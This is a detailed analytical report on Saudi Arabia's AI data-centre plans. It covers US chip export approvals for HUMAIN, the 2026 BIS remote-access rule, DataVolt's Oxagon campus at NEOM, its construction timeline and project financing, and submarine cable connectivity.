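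Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) explains that "equivalent" means the limit is on computing power, so the number of chips depends on the model. By BIS's measure, 35,000 GB300s have more than twice the computing power of the basic allowance Biden's rule would have given the whole country.

The conditions are mostly secret. Martin notes that the two governments did not announce how many chips the kingdom can buy under the partnership, and Nanda declined to discuss the terms. The most detailed account is *Buying a brain*, published in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla the month after the visit. It describes preliminary approval for a first shipment of nearly 18,000 GB300s, a requirement that they be used only in fields approved in advance, American oversight of how the data centres operate the chips, and a ban on Chinese equipment in the buildings.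 Saudi negotiators accepted safeguards but refused terms they thought would compromise the country's technological sovereignty.

For an exporter, the limit on uses could be the most troublesome of these terms. The fields Al Majalla mentions, such as an Arabic language model, healthcare and education, are largely domestic. If each new kind of foreign customer needed American consent, HUMAIN could not sell computing power as freely as Saudi Arabia sells oil. Delivery delays also matter, because each generation of chips has only a short lead over the next. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute in Washington, supports the exports but asks the US to publish its requirements and set a delivery timetable.

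### From chips to megawatts

The authorisation is in chips and the Saudi plans are in megawatts, but the conversion is simple:

IT load = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the rack

Soliman puts the requirement for one gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kW each. The GPU itself uses most of this. The rest goes to the other equipment in the rack, where 72 GB300s share 36 ordinary processors and a fast internal network. For the chips that HUMAIN may buy, and for the 600,000 that it said it planned to buy, the results are:

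35,000 × 2 kW = 70,000 kW = 70 MW

600,000 × 2 kW = 1,200,000 kW = 1.2 GW

The table also includes a plan for Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia GPUs in Riyadh, which HUMAIN announced in the same month, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2025).

| Plan | Chips | IT load at 2 kW per chip | Compared with Oxagon's 1.5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN's first shipment | 18,000 | 36 MW | 2% |
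| HUMAIN's authorisation | 35,000 | 70 MW | 5% |
| AWS in Riyadh | 150,000 | 300 MW | 20% |
| HUMAIN's plan with Nvidia | 600,000 | 1,200 MW | 80% |
| Oxagon at full size | 750,000 | 1,500 MW | 100% |

The chips authorised for HUMAIN would not fill even the first 100 MW building at Oxagon. The 600,000 chips HUMAIN plans to deploy would fill most of the campus, but not all of them are meant for Saudi Arabia. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* reports that HUMAIN added US sites to a plan that had covered only Saudi Arabia, and "up to 600,000" is the total for both countries over three years.

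HUMAIN's latest plan puts about 21,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs in 70 MW, or 3.3 kW each, so Oxagon would need only about 450,000 of them. But each one also does more work, so it uses up more of an authorisation that counts computing power. If each does three times the work of a GB300 (an assumed ratio), HUMAIN's authorisation would cover about 11,700 of them, which need only 39 MW. As chips become more efficient, a fixed authorisation fills less of a data centre, so the US would have to keep raising the limit to keep the same buildings full.

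The chips would also need replacing. If they last five years, as in the earlier cost model, an Oxagon filled with GB300s would need 150,000 new chips a year to stay the same size, more than four times HUMAIN's total authorisation. The forecast for 2034 to 2036 therefore assumes that the United States will regularly approve chip exports to the kingdom on a much larger scale than it has so far.

### What HUMAIN has installed

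HUMAIN has announced many more chips than it has reported installing. In May 2025 NVIDIA announced a plan for HUMAIN to install several hundred thousand GPUs, with up to 500 MW of capacity, over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Six months later the plan had grown to 600,000 chips over three years, and HUMAIN had assigned the first 18,000 to a cluster with Elon Musk's xAI.

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced a much smaller programme with Nvidia, of up to 84 MW and about 27,000 GPUs. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), about 6,000 B300 chips, which need 14 MW, are due from the last quarter of 2026, and, subject to final agreements, 70 MW of Vera Rubin machines should follow between June and August 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that an unnamed American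 customer would take 50 MW of the new capacity. This would be an export if the customer uses the machines to serve people outside the kingdom.

HUMAIN has not made clear whether the 84 MW is part of its earlier targets or in addition to them. If it is additional, the first cluster's 18,000 chips and the 27,000 new ones total 45,000, which exceeds the authorised 35,000 even if each Vera Rubin chip counts as only one GB300. HUMAIN would then need another approval by mid-2027, unless the American customer obtained its own.

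A loan from November 2026 suggests a similar pace. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $293 million for GPUs with an IT load of about 25 MW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). The fund also offered up to $373 million for grid connections that could supply 1 GW. HUMAIN is preparing for far more chips than it is buying. This is sensible because a substation takes years to build, but it does not show that the licences will come.

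The machines that HUMAIN has definitely switched on use MI355X chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, and were running in Saudi Arabia by the end of August 2026. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), based on a joint statement by the three companies, says they serve customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". If "beyond" means paying customers abroad, Saudi Arabia is already exporting some computing power, but the phrase comes from the sellers and the amount could be very small.

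### Who would hold the licence at Oxagon

Nanda has described this dependence on Washington in two different ways. According to Al-Eqtisadiah's report of the August interview, Nanda warned about geopolitics and treated access to chips as a risk that training and investment can't control. On 7 September, Martin quoted Nanda as saying, "We do not anticipate any challenges getting the chips we need."

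The two statements are compatible if the August one was about the industry over ten years and the September one was about DataVolt's next building. DataVolt's position had also changed by September. In the week before that month's interview, it signed its Oxagon agreement with HUMAIN, which already had a US authorisation. But the lenders DataVolt was trying to attract would also much prefer the September statement.

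How much the difference matters depends on who buys the chips. The seller normally applies for the licence and names the buyer and the final user. At Oxagon the buyer could be DataVolt, HUMAIN or a tenant. HUMAIN has the clearest path, but it has already promised much of its authorisation to other projects. A tenant such as Nebius would bring its own machines, perhaps 25,000 GB300s or 15,000 Vera Rubins for the 50 MW it may take. Those chips would still need a licence, because the requirement depends on their destination.

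If the tenants buy the chips, it is easy for Nanda to be confident, because the tenants handle the licensing paperwork. DataVolt would still bear some of the risk. A tenant that fails to get a licence has no use for the space, and DataVolt would earn nothing from a finished building without a tenant.

In 2025 DataVolt also signed its own multi-year partnership with Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around other firms' chips. MEED's *Saudi Arabia's DataVolt signs $20bn US chips deal* values the deal at $20 billion and says it covers GPU systems and racks for campuses in Saudi Arabia and the United States. At the earlier cost model's $32 million per megawatt, $20 billion would equip about 625 MW. DataVolt's two current Saudi sites total only 48 MW, enough for about $1.5 billion of this equipment if they held nothing else, so only a small part of the $20 billion in equipment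 can have reached the kingdom.

The Supermicro deal also seems inconsistent with DataVolt's role as Oxagon's landlord, since a landlord doesn't need $20 billion of servers. DataVolt may have meant to run an AI cloud itself, or to buy machines on behalf of tenants. Either way, the supply agreement doesn't authorise Supermicro to ship anything to Saudi Arabia. For that, Supermicro would need a licence that names DataVolt or its customer.

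### Chinese equipment and other chip suppliers

Nanda told Martin that DataVolt's infrastructure would not use Chinese components or technology. Al Majalla reports that the US required the same of HUMAIN's data centres, and DataVolt is unlikely to be able to host American chips on looser terms. The US worries that Chinese network equipment could give outsiders access to the systems.

DataVolt's promise would cost little to keep for servers and switches, which Western suppliers can provide. It would cost much more if it also covered the power supply, because Chinese factories make most of the world's solar panels and batteries. Fast delivery from China was also part of the case for Gulf power. The promise probably covers only equipment inside the data centre. Oxagon is to take renewable power from the grid, so other companies would own the panels.

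The ban also makes it harder for Saudi Arabia to fall back on Chinese AI chips if the US stopped granting licences. The kingdom could not install them in the same buildings as American chips, and using them elsewhere would give Washington a good reason to refuse the next American shipment. Saudi Arabia would in effect be siding with China, and customers would have to adapt software they had built for Nvidia's chips.

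AMD is a more realistic alternative to Nvidia. After the first systems went live, AMD, HUMAIN and the network equipment maker Cisco planned up to 250 MW more from 2027, with a target of up to 1 GW by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Qualcomm as another of HUMAIN's partners. These suppliers help HUMAIN bargain over prices and protect it from an Nvidia shortage, but they don't reduce its dependence on Washington, because AMD and Qualcomm are also American and their advanced AI chips fall under the same controls. The 1 GW planned with AMD alone is about 14 times the 70 MW that the 2025 authorisation would fill.

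### The new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, US controls applied to the chips but largely not to their remote use. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export under its rules. A foreign data centre could therefore rent computing power to a company that was not allowed to buy the chips, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Conditions in an individual licence, such as HUMAIN's, could still forbid this.

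The November rule closes most of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. These companies include subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts.

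The threshold for "significant" is low. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. By Nvidia's published ratings, that is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. At 2 kW each, 200 GB300s need 0.4 MW, so a 100 MW building would reach the threshold if Chinese customers used about 0.4% of its capacity. If the operator runs several sites as one system, BIS adds them together, so splitting the customers among those sites doesn't avoid the threshold.

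A data centre also comes under the rule if it starts selling that much computing power to Chinese companies after it opens. BIS then requires its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer to get a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. Nebius's customers at Oxagon would therefore concern DataVolt, which might never have dealt with them.

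Saudi Arabia loses some potential customers under the rule, but so do some of its competitors. The rule introduces a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Malaysia and Singapore already host many data centres that serve foreign customers, and chips had been easier to send there than to Saudi Arabia. However, companies with a headquarters or parent in America are exempt in those five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. According to Morrison Foerster, the restored requirement for Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. If that is correct, an American cloud company can send GPUs to Malaysia without a licence but needs one to send them to Saudi Arabia.

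### The argument in Washington

Supporters of chip exports to the Gulf say they keep a fast-growing region on American technology. Soliman argues that approved Saudi and Emirati sites let American companies serve Asia and Africa, and that the US needs computing capacity in allied countries to stay ahead of China. Customers who build on American chips and software are also likely to stay with them. This last argument is weaker if China can't supply advanced chips in large numbers, because the Gulf would then have no alternative supplier and the US could insist on stricter terms without losing the business.

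Opponents worry most about diversion to China. In November 2026 a complete rack of GB300s turned up in Shanghai. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, identified it as a sample shipped to Malaysia under licence in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got to China is unconfirmed. The case does not involve Saudi Arabia, but it shows that a licence alone doesn't stop a machine from being moved. Smuggling one rack is much easier than moving the nearly 500 racks that 35,000 chips would fill, especially out of a data centre under American oversight. At a large Saudi site, the bigger risk is probably remote use by a Chinese customer hiding its identity.

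There is also an objection to sending the computing power abroad at all. A GPU in Riyadh is one that an American company can't install in Virginia, and some of the Saudi machines are meant to train leading American models, which puts valuable software on foreign soil. Nanda's claim of a ten-year world shortage strengthens this objection, because in a real shortage every exported chip leaves an American buyer waiting. The best reply is that American data centres lack electricity, not chips. A chip that would otherwise sit unused for years until a grid connection was ready is more useful to its American owner in Saudi Arabia. This case for exporting chips would weaken once new American power plants and lines caught up with demand.

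Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that Washington relaxed its restrictions in July 2026 for approved organisations in the UAE, Saudi Arabia's closest competitor in this business. Four months later, however, Washington tightened the rules on remote access. BIS (2026) attributes that change to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so a good relationship with the Commerce Department may no longer be enough to secure access to chips.

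Members of Congress want to go further and are trying to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act. One, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. That might suit HUMAIN, which could then prove that its chips had not moved. Hancock notes that Congress has limited direct power over licences, because the executive branch issues them.

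The bills gained momentum in November from turmoil at Nvidia, after reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. Huang had been the public face of Nvidia's Gulf deals. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that Nvidia would probably honour its Gulf contracts but check more carefully who uses its chips.

American rules on chips for the Gulf changed direction three times between January 2025 and November 2026. Two presidential elections, in 2028 and 2032, fall before the earliest date in Nanda's forecast, and either could bring in an administration that wants to restore the caps. Chips already in Saudi Arabia would presumably keep running, but their replacements would need the new president's approval.

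## Building and financing the data centre at NEOM

DataVolt controls construction more directly than any other part of its business, and it began work at Oxagon in August 2026. So far it is building 100 MW, a fifteenth of the planned campus. To finish the rest between 2034 and 2036, it would have to add about 175 to 230 MW every year after 2028. DataVolt may be able to build that quickly, but borrowing the money will probably be harder.

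### From the agreement to the ground-breaking

DataVolt and NEOM signed their agreement on 10 February 2025 at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh. NEOM (2025) announced plans for a 1.5 GW campus that would run entirely on renewable power and have net-zero greenhouse gas emissions. Oxagon would lease the land to DataVolt and help with infrastructure. DataVolt would invest an initial $5 billion in the first phase, due to be operating by 2028.

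NEOM did not give the size of that phase. MEED's *Neom and DataVolt announce $5bn data centre project* (2025) treats it as the full 1.5 GW, which $5 billion could not have paid for. The money may not have been new, since DataVolt had announced $5 billion for the whole kingdom a year earlier, and Gulf Construction counts the company's Riyadh data centre as part of a $5 billion Saudi investment.

For the next 18 months the project advanced mainly through agreements. DataVolt signed a preliminary agreement with South Korea's LG Electronics for cooling equipment in September 2025. Two months later it signed a framework with HUMAIN for several gigawatts of data centres, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, DataVolt break ground on NEOM* (2026). In January 2026 *DataVolt/ NEOM*, from the project tracker MEED Projects, still listed progress at Oxagon as zero, with a contract award due in June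 and completion in December 2028.

In August 2026 Nanda told the business news site AGBI that construction would start within two to three months, according to MENA Startup Digest's *DataVolt To Start Construction of NEOM’s 1.5GW AI Data Centre Within Months*. Al-Eqtisadiah reported a wait of about 12 weeks. The companies announced the ground-breaking on 31 August, only 13 days after that article. They again chose LEAP for the announcement, so they may have timed it to fit the conference.

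NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) puts the first phase at 360 MW, of which HUMAIN and DataVolt are jointly developing 100 MW. No start date has been announced for the other 260 MW. The promise in 2025 was to complete the first phase by 2028, but the firm commitment for that year is now 100 MW.

### Thirteen months or 2028

The joint announcement says the 100 MW should be available in 2028. A week later Nanda told Martin that DataVolt would complete the building within 13 months, by about October 2027, and that no one had built such a facility faster.

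Both dates can be right if the building opens in stages. MEED wrote in its October report on Nebius, the prospective tenant for half the building, that capacity would come into service in stages from the fourth quarter of 2027. DataVolt could then switch on the first hall near Nanda's date and the last one in 2028. The safer date for counting exports from the full 100 MW is 2028.

Other developers have built at this speed. In Abilene, Texas, the American company Crusoe broke ground on two buildings with about 200 MW in June 2024 and had them running AI work about 15 months later, by September 2025. Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre of more than 100 MW in Memphis in 122 days, though it started with an empty factory. The consulting firm BCG includes a first megawatt within 12 to 24 months of the investment among its criteria for choosing a market or building partner. So 13 months for 100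 MW would be very fast, but possible for a developer with its equipment already on order.

DataVolt has been much slower to build its 12 MW centre in Tashkent. Construction began in May 2024, according to StartupScene's *Saudi DataVolt Secures $150 Million for Uzbekistan Data Centre*. Fifteen months later, the builders had finished digging and were ready to pour the foundations, according to 5 Capitals' *Environmental and Social Impact Assessment* (2025), which the consultancy wrote for DataVolt and its future lenders. The main contractor, India's Larsen & Toubro, had received its order to proceed only in March 2025.

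The schedule in that assessment had the first half of the Tashkent centre ready at the end of 2026 and the rest in March 2027. When the loan closed in June 2026, DataVolt kept the first date but moved the second to late 2027. The new date also conflicts with Al-Eqtisadiah's report that all of DataVolt's 60 MW would be running by the end of 2026, since 6 MW is not due until a year later.

Tashkent was DataVolt's first project in a country with almost no data-centre industry, on a cramped city plot beside a mosque. Oxagon, by contrast, has empty industrial land and a state-backed partner. However, it would be better to count the 13 months from the date the main contractor gets its order than from a ground-breaking ceremony. NEOM did not name a contractor in its announcement.

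### What a megawatt costs

The sums that DataVolt and its partners have announced differ by a factor of six per megawatt, partly because they cover different things.

| Project | Sum | Capacity | Per megawatt | Are chips included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxagon, first building | About $1 billion | 100 MW | $10 million | Almost certainly not |
| Oxagon, 2025 announcement | $5 billion | 1.5 GW | $3.3 million | No, and too low even for the buildings |
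| Oxagon, MEED Projects' value | $10 billion | 1.5 GW | $6.7 million | Almost certainly not |
| DataVolt's current sites | Nearly $1 billion | 60 MW | Up to $16.7 million | Probably not |
| Tashkent, loan only | Up to $150 million | 12 MW | Up to $12.5 million | No |
| Tashkent, total cost | $250 million | 12 MW | $20.8 million | No |

The Tashkent centre's contents are the best documented. 5 Capitals lists switchgear, transformers, generators and uninterruptible power supplies, but no servers. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) describes the centre as colocation space, so the tenants bring their own servers. The figure for the total cost comes from the EBRD's disclosure, which appears in *DataVolt Uzbekistan (EBRD-56480)*, a page in Early Warning System's database of development-bank projects.

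The $1 billion for Oxagon can't include the chips. At the earlier cost model's $32 million per megawatt, equipping 100 MW would take another $3.2 billion. DataVolt's agreement with Supermicro is also separate from the building costs. According to Verdict, it is only a memorandum of understanding, and the $20 billion is an estimated minimum value for the products, subject to further negotiation.

A megawatt in Tashkent would cost twice as much as one at Oxagon. Oxagon should be cheaper, because Tashkent has to spread the cost of its power line, backup equipment and design work over only 12 MW. Tashkent's ten-storey building also has a battery station on a neighbouring plot, and the $250 million may cover more than construction, since the bank's description of the project runs from design to long-term operation. But $10 million per megawatt at Oxagon is a little below Amin's industry average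 of $11 million to $12 million, and the site is remote and uses seawater cooling, so DataVolt may need more than $1 billion.

At $10 million per megawatt, the 360 MW phase would cost $3.6 billion, which DataVolt could cover with most of the original $5 billion. The full campus would cost $15 billion, and its tenants would need about $48 billion of machines to fill it.

### How the Tashkent loan works

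DataVolt plans to borrow much of the $15 billion through non-recourse loans, which lenders can recover only from the project they financed. Developers commonly finance power plants this way, including ACWA Power, Nanda's former employer. DataVolt has closed one such loan for a data centre, in Tashkent.

The developer first sets up a company that owns only the project. In Tashkent, DataVolt owns 95% of the project company and Uzbekistan's state IT Park owns 5%. The company leases the main plot for 25 years, signs up the tenants and borrows the money. If the company fails, the lenders can normally take over it and its building, but they have no claim on DataVolt's Saudi sites or on the families that own DataVolt.

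DataVolt then spent its own money. According to 5 Capitals, it planned to start building with equity and to borrow once several customers had signed. The loan came 15 months after Larsen & Toubro got its order, and until then DataVolt bore the whole risk. It could afford this for 12 MW, but at Oxagon it would have to spend far more to reach the same stage.

According to MENA Startup Digest's *DataVolt Expects Financing for Saudi AI Data Centres Within Six Months*, Nanda told AGBI that the banks examined the customers' contracts before lending and asked whether DataVolt could replace a customer that defaulted. The first 6 MW was almost fully leased. The lenders also had to decide how to divide the risks in an industry they knew less well than power or water. Nanda told Gulf Business that this was one of the world's first attempts to finance a single data centre in this way and on this scale.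 That claim is too strong, because BCG cites a $38 billion debt sale for data centres tied to the American software company Oracle, but it may well be true of a small centre with many tenants in Central Asia.

Four institutions agreed to lend up to $150 million for 12 years. The EBRD provides $78 million and the French development lender Proparco $23 million, which leaves up to $49 million for Germany's DEG and the OPEC Fund for International Development. The project costs $250 million in total, so the loan covers 60% and the owners have to supply the other $100 million.

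The tenants' rent repays the loan. The interest rate is not public, but 8% is a reasonable assumption. With equal payments over the full 12 years, the sum due each year is:

Yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the number of years. For $150 million, the payment is $19.9 million a year, or about $138 a month per kilowatt of capacity, excluding the project company's staff costs and profit.

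Lenders want a project's yearly income after running costs to exceed this payment by a safe margin. They set a minimum for the debt service coverage ratio, which is that income divided by the loan payment. With an assumed minimum of 1.3, the Tashkent company would need about $26 million a year after running costs. It could then lose 23% of that income and still pay its lenders.

### Why many tenants are harder to finance

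A data centre with a single large tenant is easier to finance because repayment depends mostly on that tenant. If Microsoft signs a 15-year lease, it will probably still be able to pay in year 14, and the bank has only one contract to read. A centre with 20 tenants has 20 contracts that end at different times, and some of the tenants may be young companies without a credit rating. The lender has to judge whether DataVolt can keep the building filled for 12 years.

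Having many tenants also reduces the risk of losing all the income. If each of 20 tenants provides 5% of the income, the Tashkent company in the example could lose four and still make its payments. With a single tenant, it would lose everything if that tenant left. Banks accept the risk of relying on one tenant when it is a hyperscaler because they consider a default very unlikely.

Oxagon's first building would fall between the two. Nebius may take half of it, but the company is much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon and has signed only a preliminary agreement. If DataVolt borrowed 60% of the cost, as in Tashkent, the loan would be $600 million. At 8% over 12 years, the loan payments would be about $80 million a year, and the building would need an income of about $103 million a year to cover them 1.3 times. If Nebius provided half of that income and then stopped paying, the remainder would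 cover only 0.65 times the payments. The lenders would probably ask for a deposit, a guarantee from someone richer, or reserves large enough to cover the payments while DataVolt looked for a new tenant.

When a project company can't pay, its lenders usually prefer to keep the business running. They often negotiate "step-in rights", which let them take over the project or bring in another operator before its contracts are terminated. Greenberg Traurig notes that in Saudi Arabia, who the main customers are often affects these rights and the rest of the financing. A large tenant will want a promise that new owners would keep its servers running. If the lenders can't rescue the project, they sell it, and DataVolt loses its equity.

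### When the chips age before the loan is repaid

If chips last five years, as assumed earlier, they will wear out twice during a 12-year loan. The tenants bear the direct loss, but each time they must decide whether to buy new machines for the same building. DataVolt's lenders therefore need tenants to stay, or others to replace them, at least twice before the loan is repaid.

The building can also become outdated. 5 Capitals describes 1,500 racks in Tashkent, averaging 8 kW each. At 2 kW per chip, a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300s needs 144 kW, 18 times as much. The Tashkent centre supports liquid cooling and could house some of these racks, but 83 of them would use its entire 12 MW and leave most of the floor empty. Oxagon is designed for dense AI machines, which suits today's demand, but its lenders still have to guess what a rack will need in 2038.

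Lending against the chips themselves is riskier. If a bank lends the full $32 million for one megawatt of machines at 8%, the borrower repays $8 million a year over five years. Over 12 years it repays only $4.2 million a year, but when the machines wear out after five years it still owes $22 million on equipment worth very little. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), shorter hardware lives are pushing lenders to consider contracted revenue, how fully customers use the machines and who bears which risk, instead of relying on the equipment's value alone. A prudent lender would therefore require a GPU loan to be repaid before the customer's contract ends.

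As a landlord, DataVolt avoids most of this risk, so it should be able to borrow more cheaply than an AI cloud company. It would lose that advantage if it used the Supermicro agreement to buy its own servers.

### The loan for Oxagon

Nanda told AGBI in August 2026 that DataVolt expected non-recourse financing for its Saudi facilities, including Oxagon, by about February 2027. In September Nanda said the loan for the first building was close, but DataVolt had not announced a signed loan by early December. Construction has started without any publicly confirmed debt, and the owners are probably paying for the early work, as in Tashkent.

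The Tashkent lenders are unlikely to finance Oxagon. DEG and Proparco finance projects in developing countries, Saudi Arabia is outside the EBRD's lending region, and the OPEC Fund normally lends outside its member states, which include Saudi Arabia. DataVolt will need commercial banks, Saudi state lenders or bond investors, who don't have a development mission to justify an unusual risk. The Tashkent loan shows that a DataVolt data centre can pass a lender's checks, but a commercial bank might not lend four times as much for Oxagon's first building.

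Saudi banks have made large non-recourse loans at NEOM. In January 2023 Alinma Bank, Riyad Bank and Saudi Awwal Bank lent $1.8 billion for workers' housing, according to Euromoney's *Best Islamic project finance deal*. That is three times what the first building would need, so the banks are big enough to finance it. But the loan ran for only 7.5 years, and the housing served NEOM's own workforce, while a data centre whose tenants are all foreign depends on a less familiar market.

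If banks lent DataVolt $600 million for a shorter term, 7.5 years at 8%, it would owe about $109 million a year instead of $80 million. It would then have to charge more rent, borrow less or persuade the banks to refinance the loan later. The extra $29 million a year is almost two-thirds of the roughly $46 million a 100 MW data centre would save each year by paying two cents per kilowatt-hour for power instead of six.

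At 60% debt, the full campus, with $15 billion of buildings, would require $9 billion in loans, or 60 times the Tashkent loan, and $6 billion from the owners. Once the first building is running, refinancing it could release some of the owners' money for the next one. Power developers grow this way, and Nanda has experience of it. But if the first building opens late or half empty, refinancing would release little money.

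### State money

Saudi Arabia could lend the money itself, as it has started to do for HUMAIN. In November, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed two loans totalling up to $667 million, according to TradeArabia's *Infra, Humain ink $667m financing deals for Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Grid connections can delay a whole project, but the part of the loans that covers up to 1 GW of them works out at about $0.37 million per megawatt, less than 4% of the cost of a building.

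The GPU part of the loan provides up to $11.7 million per megawatt for about 25 MW. If the machines cost $32 million per megawatt, HUMAIN would need about $800 million and would have to find $500 million of it elsewhere. At the lower price in HUMAIN's deal with AMD, it would need about $500 million, and the loan would cover well over half. Either way, the state is covering only part of the cost of the chips. HUMAIN is the borrower, so the money helps Oxagon only if HUMAIN spends it there.

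HUMAIN is itself seeking outside investment. The Public Investment Fund (PIF) set the company up in May 2025 and has paid for most of its growth. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the state oil company, Aramco, agreed non-binding terms in October 2025 to buy a minority stake, with PIF keeping the majority. Hancock's *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (2026) reports that Amin also wants to list HUMAIN's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. HUMAIN also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund for new Saudi data centres.

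PIF manages about $900 billion, but much of it is tied up in companies and building projects. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF has explicitly told its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign". He thinks a listing would give HUMAIN permanent capital and cheaper debt, but sees a problem with listing in 2029, when HUMAIN would be in the middle of construction with most of its spending still to come.

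The $2.5 billion fund would pay for about 230 MW of buildings at $11 million per megawatt, or for less than 60 MW if it also had to buy the chips. If the fund were used as equity alongside 60% debt, it would support about 570 MW of buildings. Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, even if developers deliver only about half of the capacity they have announced. Of this, $32 billion, or more than three-quarters, would be debt. The share in Tashkent was 60%, so lenders would have to accept a smaller proportion of equity than the development banks did there.

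HUMAIN also plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion. According to Hancock, the fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. This may attract customers who would not otherwise have come, but they would in effect pay some of their rent with HUMAIN's own investment. A lender should value a contract with such a customer less than one with a customer that chose Saudi Arabia for its price or speed.

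HUMAIN must also divide its attention between Oxagon and a separate campus in east Riyadh, for which it invited infrastructure bids in May 2026. MEED puts that campus at 6 GW, four times the size of Oxagon. The partners have not published how they will split the cost of the 100 MW at Oxagon, so it is unclear how much HUMAIN's money problems could slow DataVolt.

### NEOM's smaller plans

NEOM has also had to economise, and since DataVolt signed its agreement it has drastically cut back The Line, the 170 km linear city planned as the centre of the $500 billion project. Industry and logistics now drive NEOM's development, and Oxagon has taken "centre stage", according to the contents list of MEED's October 2026 review.

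NEOM is short of money, which makes a data centre with paying tenants attractive to it. Its chief executive, Aiman Al-Mudaifer, promoted the campus at the ground-breaking. With less construction elsewhere at NEOM, DataVolt may also find workers and equipment more easily.

But DataVolt depends on NEOM for land and infrastructure. If budget cuts delay a road, a power line or a seawater intake, DataVolt could finish its building on time and still be unable to open it. On a fully drawn loan of $600 million at 8%, each month of delay would cost about $4 million in interest alone. DataVolt's lenders will want to know who would pay for such a delay, and they have less reason to rely on a promise from NEOM than they did when PIF's budget looked unlimited.

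Besides providing loans, the state can waive customs duties, which MCIT offers to do for strategic investors in its investor catalogue. That would lower the cost of importing transformers and cooling equipment for the data centre, but it wouldn't reduce the risk of having too few customers to fill it.

### Trained operators

A data centre needs few people once it is running, but their work is demanding. DataVolt promises that the Tashkent centre will be available 99.982% of the time, which allows about 95 minutes of downtime a year. Operators have to maintain pumps, batteries and generators without switching off the tenants' machines. Liquid cooling adds the risk of a leak next to equipment worth millions of dollars.

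DataVolt has begun training certified data-centre operators early, through a three-year programme at an academy for the energy and water industries. The programme is equivalent to a university degree and has equal numbers of men and women. DataVolt also offered 100 places in a separate programme on data and AI. It expected about 400 applications and received 16,500 in four days, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. Many young Saudis want these jobs, but the number of applications doesn't measure their skill.

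A student who starts the three-year course in autumn 2026 will finish in autumn 2029, at least a year after Oxagon's first 100 MW should be running. DataVolt will therefore need experienced staff from abroad or from other Saudi companies for the opening, and HUMAIN will be recruiting the same people for its own sites. In Uzbekistan, DataVolt has started a two-year diploma with Shirin College and promised that all its operators there will be Uzbek citizens by 2029, about three years after the centre's planned opening.

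## Cables, response times and attacks on infrastructure

A finished data centre at Oxagon is useful to customers abroad only if their data can get there and back. Nanda's other two reasons for the forecast, connectivity and geography, concern this connection. The cable count is roughly right, as is the claim that half the world's people are close enough for a fast response. But most AI work can tolerate a delay of a tenth of a second, so being close attracts few customers. Since March 2026, those customers have also had to consider whether a data centre in the region would survive a war.

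### Counting the cables

Nanda expects the number of submarine cables landing in Saudi Arabia to rise from 17 to 24 within two years, Al-Eqtisadiah reports. Middle East Eye's *How Saudi Arabia is redrawing the map of the future* cites an older count of 15, with six more due within three years, from TeleGeography, the research firm that publishes the best-known public map of these cables. Seventeen is therefore a believable figure for 2026.

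The forecast of 24 is much less certain, because seven new cables would have to open by August 2028 and several of the most likely ones have stalled. *Navigating Hostile Waters*, by TeleGeography's research director, Mauldin (2026), lists five systems whose completion was on hold in March because of trouble in the Red Sea: 2Africa, Africa-1, SeaMeWe-6, Raman and India Europe Xpress. TeleGeography's map entry *SeaMeWe-6* still gives 2027 as the opening year for that cable, which would run from Singapore to Marseille and land at Yanbu, on the Saudi Red Sea coast.

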